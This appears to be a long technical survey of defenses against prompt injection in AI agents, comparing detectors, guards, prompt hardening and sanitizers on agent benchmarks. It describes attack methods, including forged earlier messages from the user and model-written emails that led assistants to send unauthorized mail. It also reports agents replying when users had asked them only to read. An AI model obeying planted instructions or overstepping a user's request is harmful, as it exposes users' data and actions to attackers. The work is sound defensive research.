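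Objective paraphrasing is a reasonable addition for tool descriptions. The operator can paraphrase each description when it is submitted and check that the new version is still accurate. Paraphrasing may also suit an agent that summarizes news or reviews and never needs an exact figure, though the results on Gemini 2.0 are a reason to test it on the model in use.

Random perturbation is a bad choice for an inbox agent that can send mail or make payments, because it corrupts the details the agent needs and leaves the attacker's English readable. A perplexity filter does less damage and takes little compute, but it would miss the attacker in the email example, who writes a polite request.

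## Choosing and testing a detector for tool outputs

A detector either passes a tool output to the agent unchanged or blocks it, so unlike random perturbation, it doesn't corrupt account numbers or links. It also requires no change to the agent or its model. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, calls detectors the easiest defense to deploy, and developers can download many of them from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Choosing one is harder, because similar-looking detectors were trained for different tasks, and their published scores are weak evidence of how they will behave inside an agent.

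### Forbidden content and planted instructions

Content-safety models sort text by subject matter. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced a model that labels both user prompts and chatbot responses. The model was trained on data collected to match a taxonomy of safety risks written for the project.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic took the same idea further. They wrote a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining the properties of household ones. A language model generated example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers produced more by translating and rewording these examples and adding known jailbreak techniques. They trained one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs. The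 output classifier scores the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway.

This worked well for chat. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. With a later version of the classifiers, the chatbot refused over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

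A detector can learn a fixed list of forbidden content because the text alone determines the label. Instructions for purifying a restricted chemical are on the list whoever asks for them, so a developer can have a model generate as many correctly labeled examples as needed. Nobody can write an equivalent list for injections, because an ordinary request, like the Paris hotel booking in AgentDojo, is an attack only when the user didn't want it. Labeling an injection correctly therefore requires both the text and the user's request, but most detectors read only the text.

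A developer could train a classifier to flag a narrower set of text, such as requests for an assistant to reveal a password, but it would miss the hotel booking. A classifier trained to flag every instruction would catch the booking but also flag a manager's legitimate requests.

Injection detectors therefore learn what planted instructions usually look like and use that as a proxy. ProtectAI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on examples of injections and harmless text. The proxy works as long as the attacker's text resembles the injection examples and the agent's ordinary tool outputs resemble the harmless ones.

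Fomin (2026, *When Benchmarks Lie*) ran both kinds of classifier on the same collection of attacks. Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections, with a false positive rate of 3.0%. ProtectAI's detector caught none of the harmful requests, which is reasonable for an injection detector, but it also caught only 8% of the indirect injections. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of the indirect injections, with a false positive rate of 0.4%. A developer who moves Llama Guard from the user's prompt to the tool outputs is using the wrong kind of classifier, but switching to an injection detector doesn't by itself solve the problem.

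### A detector that stopped attacks and tasks

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues added ProtectAI's detector to a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo. The detector scanned every tool output, and the software aborted the run whenever it flagged one. Attack success fell to about 8%, but the agent completed the user's task in only 21% of attacked runs, compared with 50% without a defense. Some of that loss came from correct alarms, since an abort ends the user's task along with the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that false positives significantly reduced utility.

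Liu later measured the same detector's false alarm rate on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs, enough to stop 69% of the user tasks with no attacker present. False alarms probably also affected the 8% figure by preventing some of the attacks, since an agent that aborts on a harmless output never reaches an injection that comes later.

### Replaying tool calls without the agent

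Liu's study is the most useful evidence for anyone choosing a detector, because it tests released detectors on the text an agent would give them. Developers had usually compared detectors on collections of prompts or on BIPIA. Mozilla.ai, for example, compared nine guardrails in 2025 on BIPIA's email and table tasks and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively. Nobody had checked whether such scores hold for tool outputs, or whether the detectors had been trained on the benchmark.

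AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for every user task. Liu first replayed these calls with no language model and no attack, and recorded each output exactly as the agent would have received it. Since there was no attack, any alarm on these outputs is a false one. The replay produced 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench.

Next, Liu placed an attack at every point in the AgentDojo environment where an outsider could write, and ran the same calls again. In this method, called differential replay, an output counts as injected if it differs from its clean version and as harmless otherwise. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the attack text, but this failed because AgentDojo converts its data to YAML, a plain-text format for records, and the conversion breaks long passages into new lines. The search therefore labeled every output containing one of the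 main attacks as harmless, so a detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

τ-bench has no attacks of its own, so Liu added InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions to product names in the retail catalog, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write. For BIPIA, Liu used only the half of the attacks that the benchmark reserves for testing.

### What fifteen detectors caught and flagged

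The table shows eight of the fifteen detectors. False alarms are at each detector's default threshold, and detection is at 1% FPR.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS (2023) | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
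| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (2025) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor (2026) | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron (2026) | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard had the best BIPIA score of the fifteen detectors, but it missed 98% of AgentDojo's injections when held to a tolerable false-alarm rate. A team that had followed the Mozilla.ai comparison would have installed PIGuard.

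PIGuard fails because it scores some harmless outputs as high as injected ones. At its default threshold, it flagged 73% of the injected AgentDojo outputs. But in one banking task, it also gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a tool's short confirmation that a password had been updated. A threshold high enough to let most such messages through also lets through nearly all the injections.

A detector's false alarm rate on ordinary prose did not predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but it flagged two thirds of the τ-bench outputs, which are database records in JSON and contain no instructions.

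Detectors that raised more false alarms on AgentDojo also tended to raise more on τ-bench. Liu compared the detectors' rankings on each pair of benchmarks using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation for false alarms on these two agent benchmarks was 0.67. For detection, it was only 0.28 between the same two benchmarks and 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and neither correlation was statistically significant. A team can therefore learn something about false alarms from other people's tests, but it can't rely on a published ranking to identify the detector that will catch the most injections.

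The AgentDojo detection figures probably make the detectors look somewhat better than they would in use. Liu set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used to score the detector, but an operator has to choose it in advance. Those outputs were also easier to classify correctly. Differential replay counts an output as harmless only if the attack didn't change it, which leaves out every output an outsider could write in. Liu's counts imply that PIGuard flagged about 42% of the clean versions of the excluded outputs, compared with 20% of the rest. An inbox agent would face the harder kind because it mostly reads text from outsiders.

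The sample is also small. The 585 harmless outputs in the main AgentDojo test appear to be 195 different outputs, each counted three times, once per attack template. One or two unusual outputs can therefore determine where the 1% threshold falls. This matters little for PIGuard, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 4.4%, but the interval runs from 27% to 75% for a Llama model that Liu asked to judge outputs after showing it the user's request.

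### The form of the training data

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could search it for the benchmarks. The data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of its harmless emails. None of the test attacks appeared, but the same people wrote both halves and inserted the attacks into the same kinds of document. A high score on the test half therefore shows mainly that PIGuard can recognize attacks similar to those it was trained on.

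Training on the exact words of an attack did not help PIGuard detect them in tool outputs. Its training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 in τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one it had not.

Horizon-Labs, by contrast, led on both agent benchmarks, even though Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the five public datasets of agent-style injections it was trained on. Those datasets consist of instructions planted in documents and tool responses, the same form of input that the agent benchmarks produce. Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs determines where a detector works.

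The evidence for this conclusion is strong for PIGuard and weaker for the rest. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs published enough to check, and only nine of the InjecAgent attacks were new to PIGuard. Sheltron was trained on agent inputs, according to its documentation, but it caught just 20% of AgentDojo's injections. Prompt Guard 2, whose documentation doesn't mention agent inputs, caught 69%. AgentDojo's attacks openly address the model and give it instructions, much like a direct attack typed into a chat window. Liu suggests that this is why Prismor, which was trained on prompts, does well on AgentDojo and poorly on τ-bench. This similarity may also explain Prompt Guard 2's result on AgentDojo, but Prompt Guard 2 held up much better than Prismor on τ-bench, so the form of the training data can't be the only factor.

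Fomin trained new classifiers instead of testing released ones and found a similar problem. The classifiers, called probes, use a language model's internal activations to predict whether its input is malicious. Fomin collected 18 datasets with 105,000 examples and tested the probes in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation splits every dataset, so the probe trains on one part of each and is tested on another. Leave-one-dataset-out testing keeps one whole dataset out of training and uses it only for testing.

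Fomin compared detectors' AUC under cross-validation with their AUC when the test dataset was new. AUC is the probability that a random malicious text scores higher than a random harmless one. For a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Accuracy on individual datasets fell by 1 to 25 points.

The result for ordinary email is the most relevant to an inbox agent. One of the datasets was Enron's archive of business emails, all harmless. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the test emails when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had trained on no Enron emails. A vendor that tests on emails from the same source as its training data could truthfully advertise a false-positive rate below 1%, while a customer whose email looks different could get false alarms on about one in six messages.

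Probes can get good scores without learning much about attacks, because many datasets contain only malicious or only harmless text. A probe can classify Enron emails correctly just by recognizing their formatting. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Fomin also tried seven standard ways of making classifiers rely less on such clues, but none eliminated the problem. The best threshold also varied by dataset, from 0.01 to 0.73, so a threshold chosen on one source of text may be badly wrong for another.

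Developers can remove some false alarms by changing how they present a tool output to the detector. When Liu removed the YAML field names and left only the values, PIGuard's false alarms on AgentDojo fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in detection. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of the text, and switching from a generic label to the one for tool results cut its false alarms on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. These changes require no retraining, but they don't fix a detector trained on the wrong inputs. Even without the field names, PIGuard caught only 3% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

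An average detection rate can also hide a detector's failure on one class of attacks. In some BIPIA injections, the attacker asks for an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, but the next best detector caught 39% and all the others 20% or less. AgentDojo doesn't reveal this weakness because all its attackers want an action, such as a payment. The missed class is less dangerous for an agent that can move money, but it may be the main risk for one that only writes summaries.

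The detection rates are upper bounds because all of Liu's attacks were static, and an attacker who adapts to the detector would lower them. The tools were simulated, and real web pages and long documents are messier than AgentDojo's records. Liu also chose where to put the τ-bench attacks, and putting them elsewhere, such as in product reviews, might have favored different detectors. Liu did not test commercial detectors offered only as online services. The false alarms are still just as worrying despite these limits, since they occur without any attacker.

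### Web pages

Browser agents read a third form of input, which combines page text with screenshots. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested existing guard models on four sets of injected pages. Prompt Guard 2 caught 92.8% of the injections in one set (EIA), but 2.6% and 2.1% in two others and none in VPI-Bench, which contains visual injections. These results fit Liu's finding that a detector's score on one kind of input is a poor predictor of its score on another.

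Prompt Guard 1 appeared to do much better on the set that Chen and colleagues built, catching 93.4% of the injected pages, but it also flagged about 81% of the harmless ones. EIA and VPI-Bench contain no harmless pages, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on both.

Chen and colleagues trained a guard, WebAgentGuard, on pages that GPT-5 generated across 164 topics and 230 design styles. Half of the pages contained a planted instruction. The guard also receives the user's request. It runs while the agent is choosing its next action, and if it raises an alert, the software asks the user for approval before continuing. The guard takes about three seconds and the agent takes five to eight, so the guard adds no noticeable delay.

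The larger version of WebAgentGuard caught 98.4% of injections on pages like those in its training data, 93.7% on EIA, 90.2% on a set of pop-up attacks and 87.6% on VPI-Bench. With a browser agent built on Gemini 2.0 Pro, the attack success rate on VPI-Bench's pages fell from 84–97% to zero. Only EIA came entirely from other researchers, and Prompt Guard 2 had done almost as well on it. Some of the WebAgentGuard team had also helped create VPI-Bench, and the team built the pop-up set from a published attack.

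The false alarms are less reassuring, since the reported figures imply that the guard flagged about 8% of harmless pages in the pop-up set. A user whose task opens 25 harmless pages would see about two false warnings. Chen and colleagues found that the guard lowered the agent's success on ordinary shopping and map tasks, especially shopping tasks, which take more steps. Allowing the user to give a flagged page one-time approval recovered part of the loss. This approach relies on the user checking the page properly, and people who see many false warnings may stop doing so.

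### Chat guards on a command-line agent

Nguyen and colleagues tested how well a content-safety model detects injections when it is simply asked about them. Their benchmark, INFUSE, has 40 tasks such as fixing bugs, organizing files and configuring software. The agent works in an isolated container and issues one shell command per turn. The 56 attacks fall into five categories: stealing data, altering data, gaining privileges, corrupting the system and installing malicious software. A language model read each trajectory to judge whether the attack had worked.

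The comparison of defenses covered five models, 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Attacks on undefended agents succeeded 58.2% of the time on this subset, about three times the average for the whole benchmark. In the defended runs, either Llama Guard 3 or Qwen3Guard screened everything the agent read. The software prompted the guard model to judge whether each text was an attempt to override instructions or inject malicious behavior, and replaced any text it flagged with a placeholder. Attacks still succeeded 44.0% of the time with Llama Guard 3 and 43.8% with Qwen3Guard.

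Changing the agent's prompt worked much better. The software put the user's task in brackets, told the model to follow only the bracketed text, and repeated this instruction after every tool output. Nguyen and colleagues call this instructional hardening. The attack success rate fell to 14.3%. The table gives the averages for all the defenses compared.

| Defense | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
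| Llama Guard 3 | 44.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing each output | 41.9% |
| Labeled markers around each output | 25.7% |
| Instructional hardening | 14.3% |

Paraphrasing made attacks slightly more successful on two of the five models, which is another reason to test it on the model in use. Hardening raised the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by 42 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 9 for GPT-4o mini, but lowered it by 17 for Gemma 3 12B.

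These results are a good reason not to reuse a chat guard, but they don't show that hardening beats a good injection detector. Both guards were content-safety models used for a task they weren't trained for, and the comparison included neither Prompt Guard nor Horizon-Labs. For four of the five models, the prompt-based defenses ran on only seven of the ten tasks, so the averages don't all cover the same cases. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and none targeted the brackets or the reminders.

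The judge is another source of error. On a sample of 211 runs that people had also labeled, it missed 24 of the 60 in which the agent had complied with the attack. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the judge's error rate on the full data may be lower. Even so, the true attack success rates could well be higher than reported.

In INFUSE, models that took more steps on the harmless versions of the tasks tended to be easier to attack, with a correlation of about 0.50 across models. But within a single model, run length had almost no relation to whether the attack succeeded. The models with longer runs may differ in some other way, such as being more willing to carry out extra work they come across. These data don't show that shortening a particular agent's runs would protect it.

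The software around the model made a large difference to whether attacks worked. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 cases in which an attack had worked and repeated them with the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding agents. Only 22% of the attacks worked again. Some decline was likely because they selected only successes and a repeated run can turn out differently. Still, the drop is large enough that a team should measure attack success in the agent software it uses.

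### How many alarms are real

A detection rate and a false-positive rate still don't tell the operator how much to trust an alarm. That also depends on how common injections are. If *p* is the share of tool outputs that contain an injection, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose one tool output in 1,000 contains an injection, and the operator uses Prompt Guard 2 at a 1% false positive rate, where it catches 69.4% of AgentDojo's injections. Among 100,000 outputs, it would correctly flag about 69 injections and wrongly flag 999 harmless outputs, so only about 6.5% of the flagged outputs would contain an injection.

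| Injected outputs | Detection | FPR | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 69.4% | 1% | 6.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 69.4% | 0.1% | 41% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69.4% | 1% | 0.7% |

Even a detector that caught every injection would raise about ten false alarms for every correct alarm. Cutting false alarms to a tenth helps far more than improving detection, so it makes sense to reject detectors with many false alarms first and then compare the detection rates of the rest.

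Confirming that a false-positive rate is low takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* independent outputs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 AgentDojo outputs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.9%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless outputs with no alarms.

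### The order of checks

The cheapest checks eliminate the most candidates, so a team should do them first. The order below builds on Liu's recommendations.

1. **Decide what an alarm will do.** The software can drop the output, stop the task or ask the user. This determines how many false alarms the team can accept. An agent that asks the user can afford more of them than one that silently deletes emails, but not so many that the user starts approving everything.
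2. **Measure false alarms on the agent's own harmless outputs.** The team should record outputs from every tool the agent uses, including plenty of text from outsiders, and check that nobody has planted anything in them. It should then run each candidate as its documentation specifies, with the right source labels and input lengths, and count how many tasks would have stopped. This requires no attacks and no runs of the agent.
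3. **Set the threshold on some of these outputs and check it on the rest.** If one tool produces most of the false alarms, it may need its own threshold or a simpler output format.
4. **Measure detection at that threshold.** The team can plant known attacks wherever an outsider could write and label the outputs by differential replay. It should report the results separately for each tool and each type of attacker goal, since one good average can hide a type of attack that the detector nearly always misses.
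5. **Find out what the detector trained on.** A published score on BIPIA or AgentDojo means little if the training data included the same benchmark. If the developers don't disclose their data, the team should rely on its own measurements and write some of the test attacks itself.
6. **Run the whole agent with and without the detector.** The team should compare attack success and utility, and include a version with instructional hardening and no detector, because hardening costs little to try. A detector that adds nothing to it isn't worth its false alarms.
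7. **Attack the detector that remains.** Someone who knows which detector the team has chosen should revise the injections until they get through, because a real attacker can download the same model and do this too.

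## Giving the filter the user's task, or letting it clean the text

Most detectors read only the tool output, but whether an instruction in it is legitimate depends on what the user asked for. If a supplier writes that a short confirmation from the user's assistant would be enough, the agent should send one when the user told it to answer routine supplier emails, but not when the user asked only for a summary. A detector that scores the email alone can't be right in both cases.

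Developers have tried two fixes. One is to show the filter the user's request, so that it can judge the tool output against the task. The other is to have the filter delete the text it flags instead of blocking the whole output, so that the agent loses a sentence rather than an entire email. Several recent systems do both.

### The same email under two requests

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause. One version says that the assistant already has permission to send something, and the other says only that a reply from the assistant would be welcome. Neither version uses the usual wording of injections. They paired the emails with two kinds of user request, a restrictive one that asks the agent only to read and a permissive one that lets it reply.

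They first ran Meta's Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 on all 8,400 emails without showing the filters the user's request. They counted the emails asserting authority as the malicious ones and measured AUROC, the same measure as Fomin's AUC. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5.

The scores are this low partly because Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian kept the phrases that such detectors learn to recognize out of the emails. A classifier trained on claims of authority could probably tell the two versions apart from the text. That still wouldn't determine which emails to flag, because the agent should reply to both versions under the permissive request and to neither under the restrictive one.

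Agents also struggled with this distinction. Under the permissive request, Llama 3.3 70B correctly replied to more than 97% of the emails. Under the restrictive request, it still replied to 50% of the neutral emails and 54% of those asserting authority. The false claim of authority added only four points, so most of the failure came from the model overstepping the request with no attacker involved. SecAlign, a version fine-tuned to resist injections, replied even more often under the restrictive request.

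### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain these failures with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, and it describes each norm with five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same parameters to an agent's actions. For the email that asks the agent to send private documents to an outside address, they would be:

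- **Sender:** who made the request. Here it is a stranger, though the email may pretend otherwise.
- **Receiver:** who gets the result, in this case the owner of the outside address.
- **Subject:** whose data or interests are at stake. The documents may concern the user's colleagues as well as the user.
- **Information type:** what data or action the request involves, here private documents and an outgoing email.
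- **Transmission principle:** what authority permits the action. The user asked for a summary, so nothing does.

Changing one value can make the action appropriate. For example, it is normal to send the same documents to the user's accountant when the user asks. An attacker can therefore succeed by misleading the agent about a value, for example by making a request appear to come from the user.

To test this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to attack an assistant running on the same model, under a restrictive request. The attacking model could revise each email up to 15 times in each of three attempts. It got the assistant to send an unauthorized email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. Without further revision, the best emails also worked on Gemini 3 Pro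 in 93% of cases and on GPT-5.4 in 63%. The assistant had been instructed to send mail directly where appropriate and not to ask the user first, which probably raised these rates.

Clearer limits from the user helped considerably when there was no attacker. In one test, a colleague's email thread combined a task the user had authorized with a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user said that external messages needed approval, the rates fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12% for GPT-5.2.

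### What the impossibility argument assumes

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. The attacker chooses an action that would be appropriate if some claim were true, and then makes the claim. An agent that accepts such claims will carry out the attack, but one that rejects them will also refuse when the claim is true. Even if the agent gets all five parameters right, the attacker can invent a reason why the action serves the user, such as an important client who is about to leave.

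Their appendix states part of this as a theorem. It takes two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which the action is appropriate and one in which it is an attack. If the agent acts with probability *p* on what it sees, then

P(act in the attack) + P(refuse in the legitimate case) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

At least one of the two error probabilities must therefore be 50% or more.

The theorem holds only if the two situations still look identical after the agent has made every check it can. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such a pair need not exist in every deployment and that a trusted verifier would remove the ambiguity. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a claimed approval that the agent can check. If an email says that a department head has approved a travel refund, the agent could look up the approval in the expense system, where a false claim would have no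 matching record. An agent that checked the user's sent mail should also catch many forged messages from the user. The check has to use a source the attacker can't write to, so a second email can't confirm the first.

Some claims, such as how impatient a client is, can't be checked against any record. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an attacker can invent endless contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. But an agent doesn't have to verify every claim it reads. A developer could require a recorded approval for payments and outgoing documents, and have the agent ask the user when there isn't one. Asking takes the user's time and makes the agent less autonomous. The paper's title is broader than its theorem, and the argument is strongest for agents that never ask the user.

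The theorem also doesn't cover how often the two errors occur or how much harm they do. Suppose a share *q* of the requests that the agent can't verify are attacks, a successful attack does harm *A*, and wrongly refusing a request does harm *R*. Refusing does less harm on average when *qA* > (1 − *q*)*R*. If one such request in 1,000 is an attack, refusing is better only when a successful attack does more than 999 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That may well be true of leaking private documents, but it is unlikely for confirming a meeting, so a developer could reasonably set different rules for the two actions.

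### Judges that see the request

In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary language model as a guard, without special training. When the email agent fetches its twelve messages, the guard reads them first and decides whether they contain an injection. If they do, it copies out the injected passage. The copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the software looks for the same words in the same order, allows any characters between them, and deletes the match. The agent then summarizes what remains. Shi, Zhu and colleagues argue that the guard can use the user's task to spot a request that doesn't belong, even when its wording is innocent.

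The guard has to be a fairly capable model. GPT-3.5 didn't recognize the term "prompt injection" and missed 60% of the injected outputs on AgentDojo. Adding a definition to its instructions cut this to 16% but raised its false-positive rate from 0.06% to 11%. GPT-4.1 missed 0.13% and had a false-positive rate of 0.56%. Among the open Qwen3 models, the 32-billion-parameter model made almost no errors, while the 0.6-billion-parameter model either flagged most harmless outputs or missed most attacks, depending on whether it reasoned before answering.

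Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, trained a classifier to sort tool outputs into three classes instead of two: those with an instruction that conflicts with the user's task, those with an instruction that supports it, and those with no instruction. They included the second class because many tools return useful advice, such as a grammar checker's suggestion that a writing assistant simplify a sentence.

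AlignSentinel gets its evidence from attention, the numbers that record how strongly each token draws on earlier tokens while a language model reads. It works in four steps:

1. Pair every token in the tool output with every token in the user's request.
2. For each pair, list the attention values from all of the model's layers and heads, which are the parallel attention calculations within a layer. A model with *L* layers and *H* heads gives *L* × *H* numbers per pair.
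3. Pass each list through a small neural network and average the results over all pairs.
4. Classify the average into one of the three classes.

In the email example, the attention from the attacker's message to the request for a summary should be weak, which would mark the message as conflicting. On simulated tool outputs, AlignSentinel missed 2% to 3% of attacks across three open models and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other outputs. Prompt Guard 2 missed 70% to 100% of attacks, depending on the subject area. Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate both the training and test outputs, but AlignSentinel also made almost no errors on the tool-use part of IHEval, an existing benchmark of conflicting instructions. They did not test it on AgentDojo, so its effect on an agent's work there is unknown. AlignSentinel also needs attention values, which companies selling access to closed models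 don't normally provide, but a developer could get them by running a small open model alongside the agent.

Comparing a tool output with the user's request works best when the request is narrow. An agent asked for a summary has no reason to send documents, so the attacker's email stands out. But the agent also has no reason to forward a file that a manager asks for, so a judge might flag the manager's email even though the summary should mention it. When the request is broad, such as to deal with the whole inbox, the comparison no longer separates the attacker's email from the manager's.

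### Sanitizers

Bhagwatkar and colleagues placed one filter on each side of the tool. Their tool-output firewall, the Sanitizer, is a language model that receives the user's task and the tool output. It removes any request for an action unrelated to the task and writes out the rest in the original format, so the email agent reads only a rewritten copy of the twelve messages.

The other filter, the Minimizer, checks the agent's outgoing tool calls and strips out private data that the task doesn't need. If the attacker's instruction got past the Sanitizer, the Minimizer might still remove the confidential text from the email. It can also damage legitimate calls. In one travel task, the agent tried to look up the prices of four hotels, and the Minimizer replaced those hotels with four famous ones that the agent hadn't mentioned.

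Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to do the cleaning. They started with 19,000 ordinary examples, each with an instruction and some data, and planted instructions from other examples in the data. The filter learned to reproduce the clean data by minimizing

−log *p*(clean data | user's request, received data)

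They kept unattacked examples in the training set so the filter would learn to leave harmless text alone. They also cut some of the data off abruptly, because early versions deleted an injection and then invented an ending for the text. For structured tool outputs in JSON, the software filters each field separately and reassembles the record, which keeps the format valid. In the inbox, DataFilter should copy out the eleven ordinary emails and drop the attacker's request.

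DataFilter provides the most direct evidence that giving the filter the user's request helps. In a preliminary experiment, Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a filter without the request. No attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, but the filter also deleted harmless instructions that the tasks needed. However, DataFilter worked poorly when it received a long user message that included tool descriptions and policies, so a developer may have to extract the actual request first.

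In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) extracted the data the agent needs instead of searching for text to delete. Before each tool call, a model specifies the expected data, its format, and the limits on its values. After the call, the model extracts only the data that fits. If the agent needs a meeting date, it receives only the date, not an instruction hidden in the meeting's description.

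Extraction doesn't work for the email summary, because the agent needs the full text. For such cases, Yu and colleagues added a second module, CheckTool, which shows the emails to a model and checks whether the model proposes a tool call. If there is no proposed call, the emails go to the agent. Otherwise, the software can reject the emails or ask the model to remove the passages that prompted the call. The attacker's request to send documents would probably trigger this check, but so might the manager's request to forward a file.

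### Results and costs on AgentDojo

The table shows each defense's results without and with the filter. The parsing rows use extraction followed by CheckTool.

| Defense | Agent's model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, GPT-4.1 guard | GPT-4.1 | not reported | 64.3% → 72.0% | 54.5% → 0.0% |
| Sanitizer | GPT-4o | 83.0% → 74.1% | 50.0% → 69.2% | 57.7% → 0.0% |
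| DataFilter | GPT-4o | 81.4% → 79.4% | 46.7% → 72.5% | 42.2% → 0.2% |
| Parsing | gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% → 48.5% | 56.3% → 52.4% | 26.5% → 0.5% |
| Parsing | Qwen3 32B | 83.5% → 45.4% | 66.0% → 47.4% | 29.8% → 0.1% |

Small differences between rows mean little because the teams used different models and attacks. For ASR, PromptArmor also counts an attacker's goal as reached if any of four attacks works, but it averages utility over the four.

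All of these defenses nearly eliminated the benchmark's attacks, so it is more useful to compare their effects on ordinary work. DataFilter lowered the agent's benign utility by two points. When Wang, Chen and colleagues reproduced PromptArmor with GPT-4o as the agent, the drop was nine points, because PromptArmor sometimes removed harmless content. Parsing lowered Qwen3's benign utility by 38 points. About half of that drop came from extraction, which alone left benign utility at 64%, and the other half came from CheckTool, which often misclassified ordinary data as a trigger.

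The Sanitizer's effect on benign utility is less clear. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report benign utility of 74% in their main comparison but 68% in their breakdown by environment. They examined nine tasks that the agent failed more often with the Sanitizer than without it, and attributed the failures to the Sanitizer's deletions in only two. On τ-bench, the Sanitizer also reduced ASR to zero. Unlike the detector they tested there, it didn't reduce benign utility, which was 59% with the Sanitizer and 52% without a defense.

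Rewriting every tool output takes time. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the AgentDojo tasks took 511 seconds without a defense and 1,697 seconds with the Sanitizer. The median number of tokens the models wrote per task rose from 271 to 723. DataFilter uses a much smaller model, and Wang, Chen and colleagues estimate from published prices and speeds that it would add about half a second and $0.0004 to a GPT-4o task. PromptArmor's guard writes out only the injected passage, so it should be quicker than a full rewrite by the same model.

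### Weak benchmarks and stronger attacks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that a simple prompt can saturate the existing benchmarks partly because the attacks are weak and easy to recognize, so they do not take their own near-zero attack rates as proof that the Sanitizer is secure. Besides the faults they repaired in AgentDojo, they found a more serious one in Agent Security Bench, where the agent plans a task in at least two steps and chooses tools for each. The benchmark added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent hadn't chosen them, then counted any use of those tools as a successful attack.

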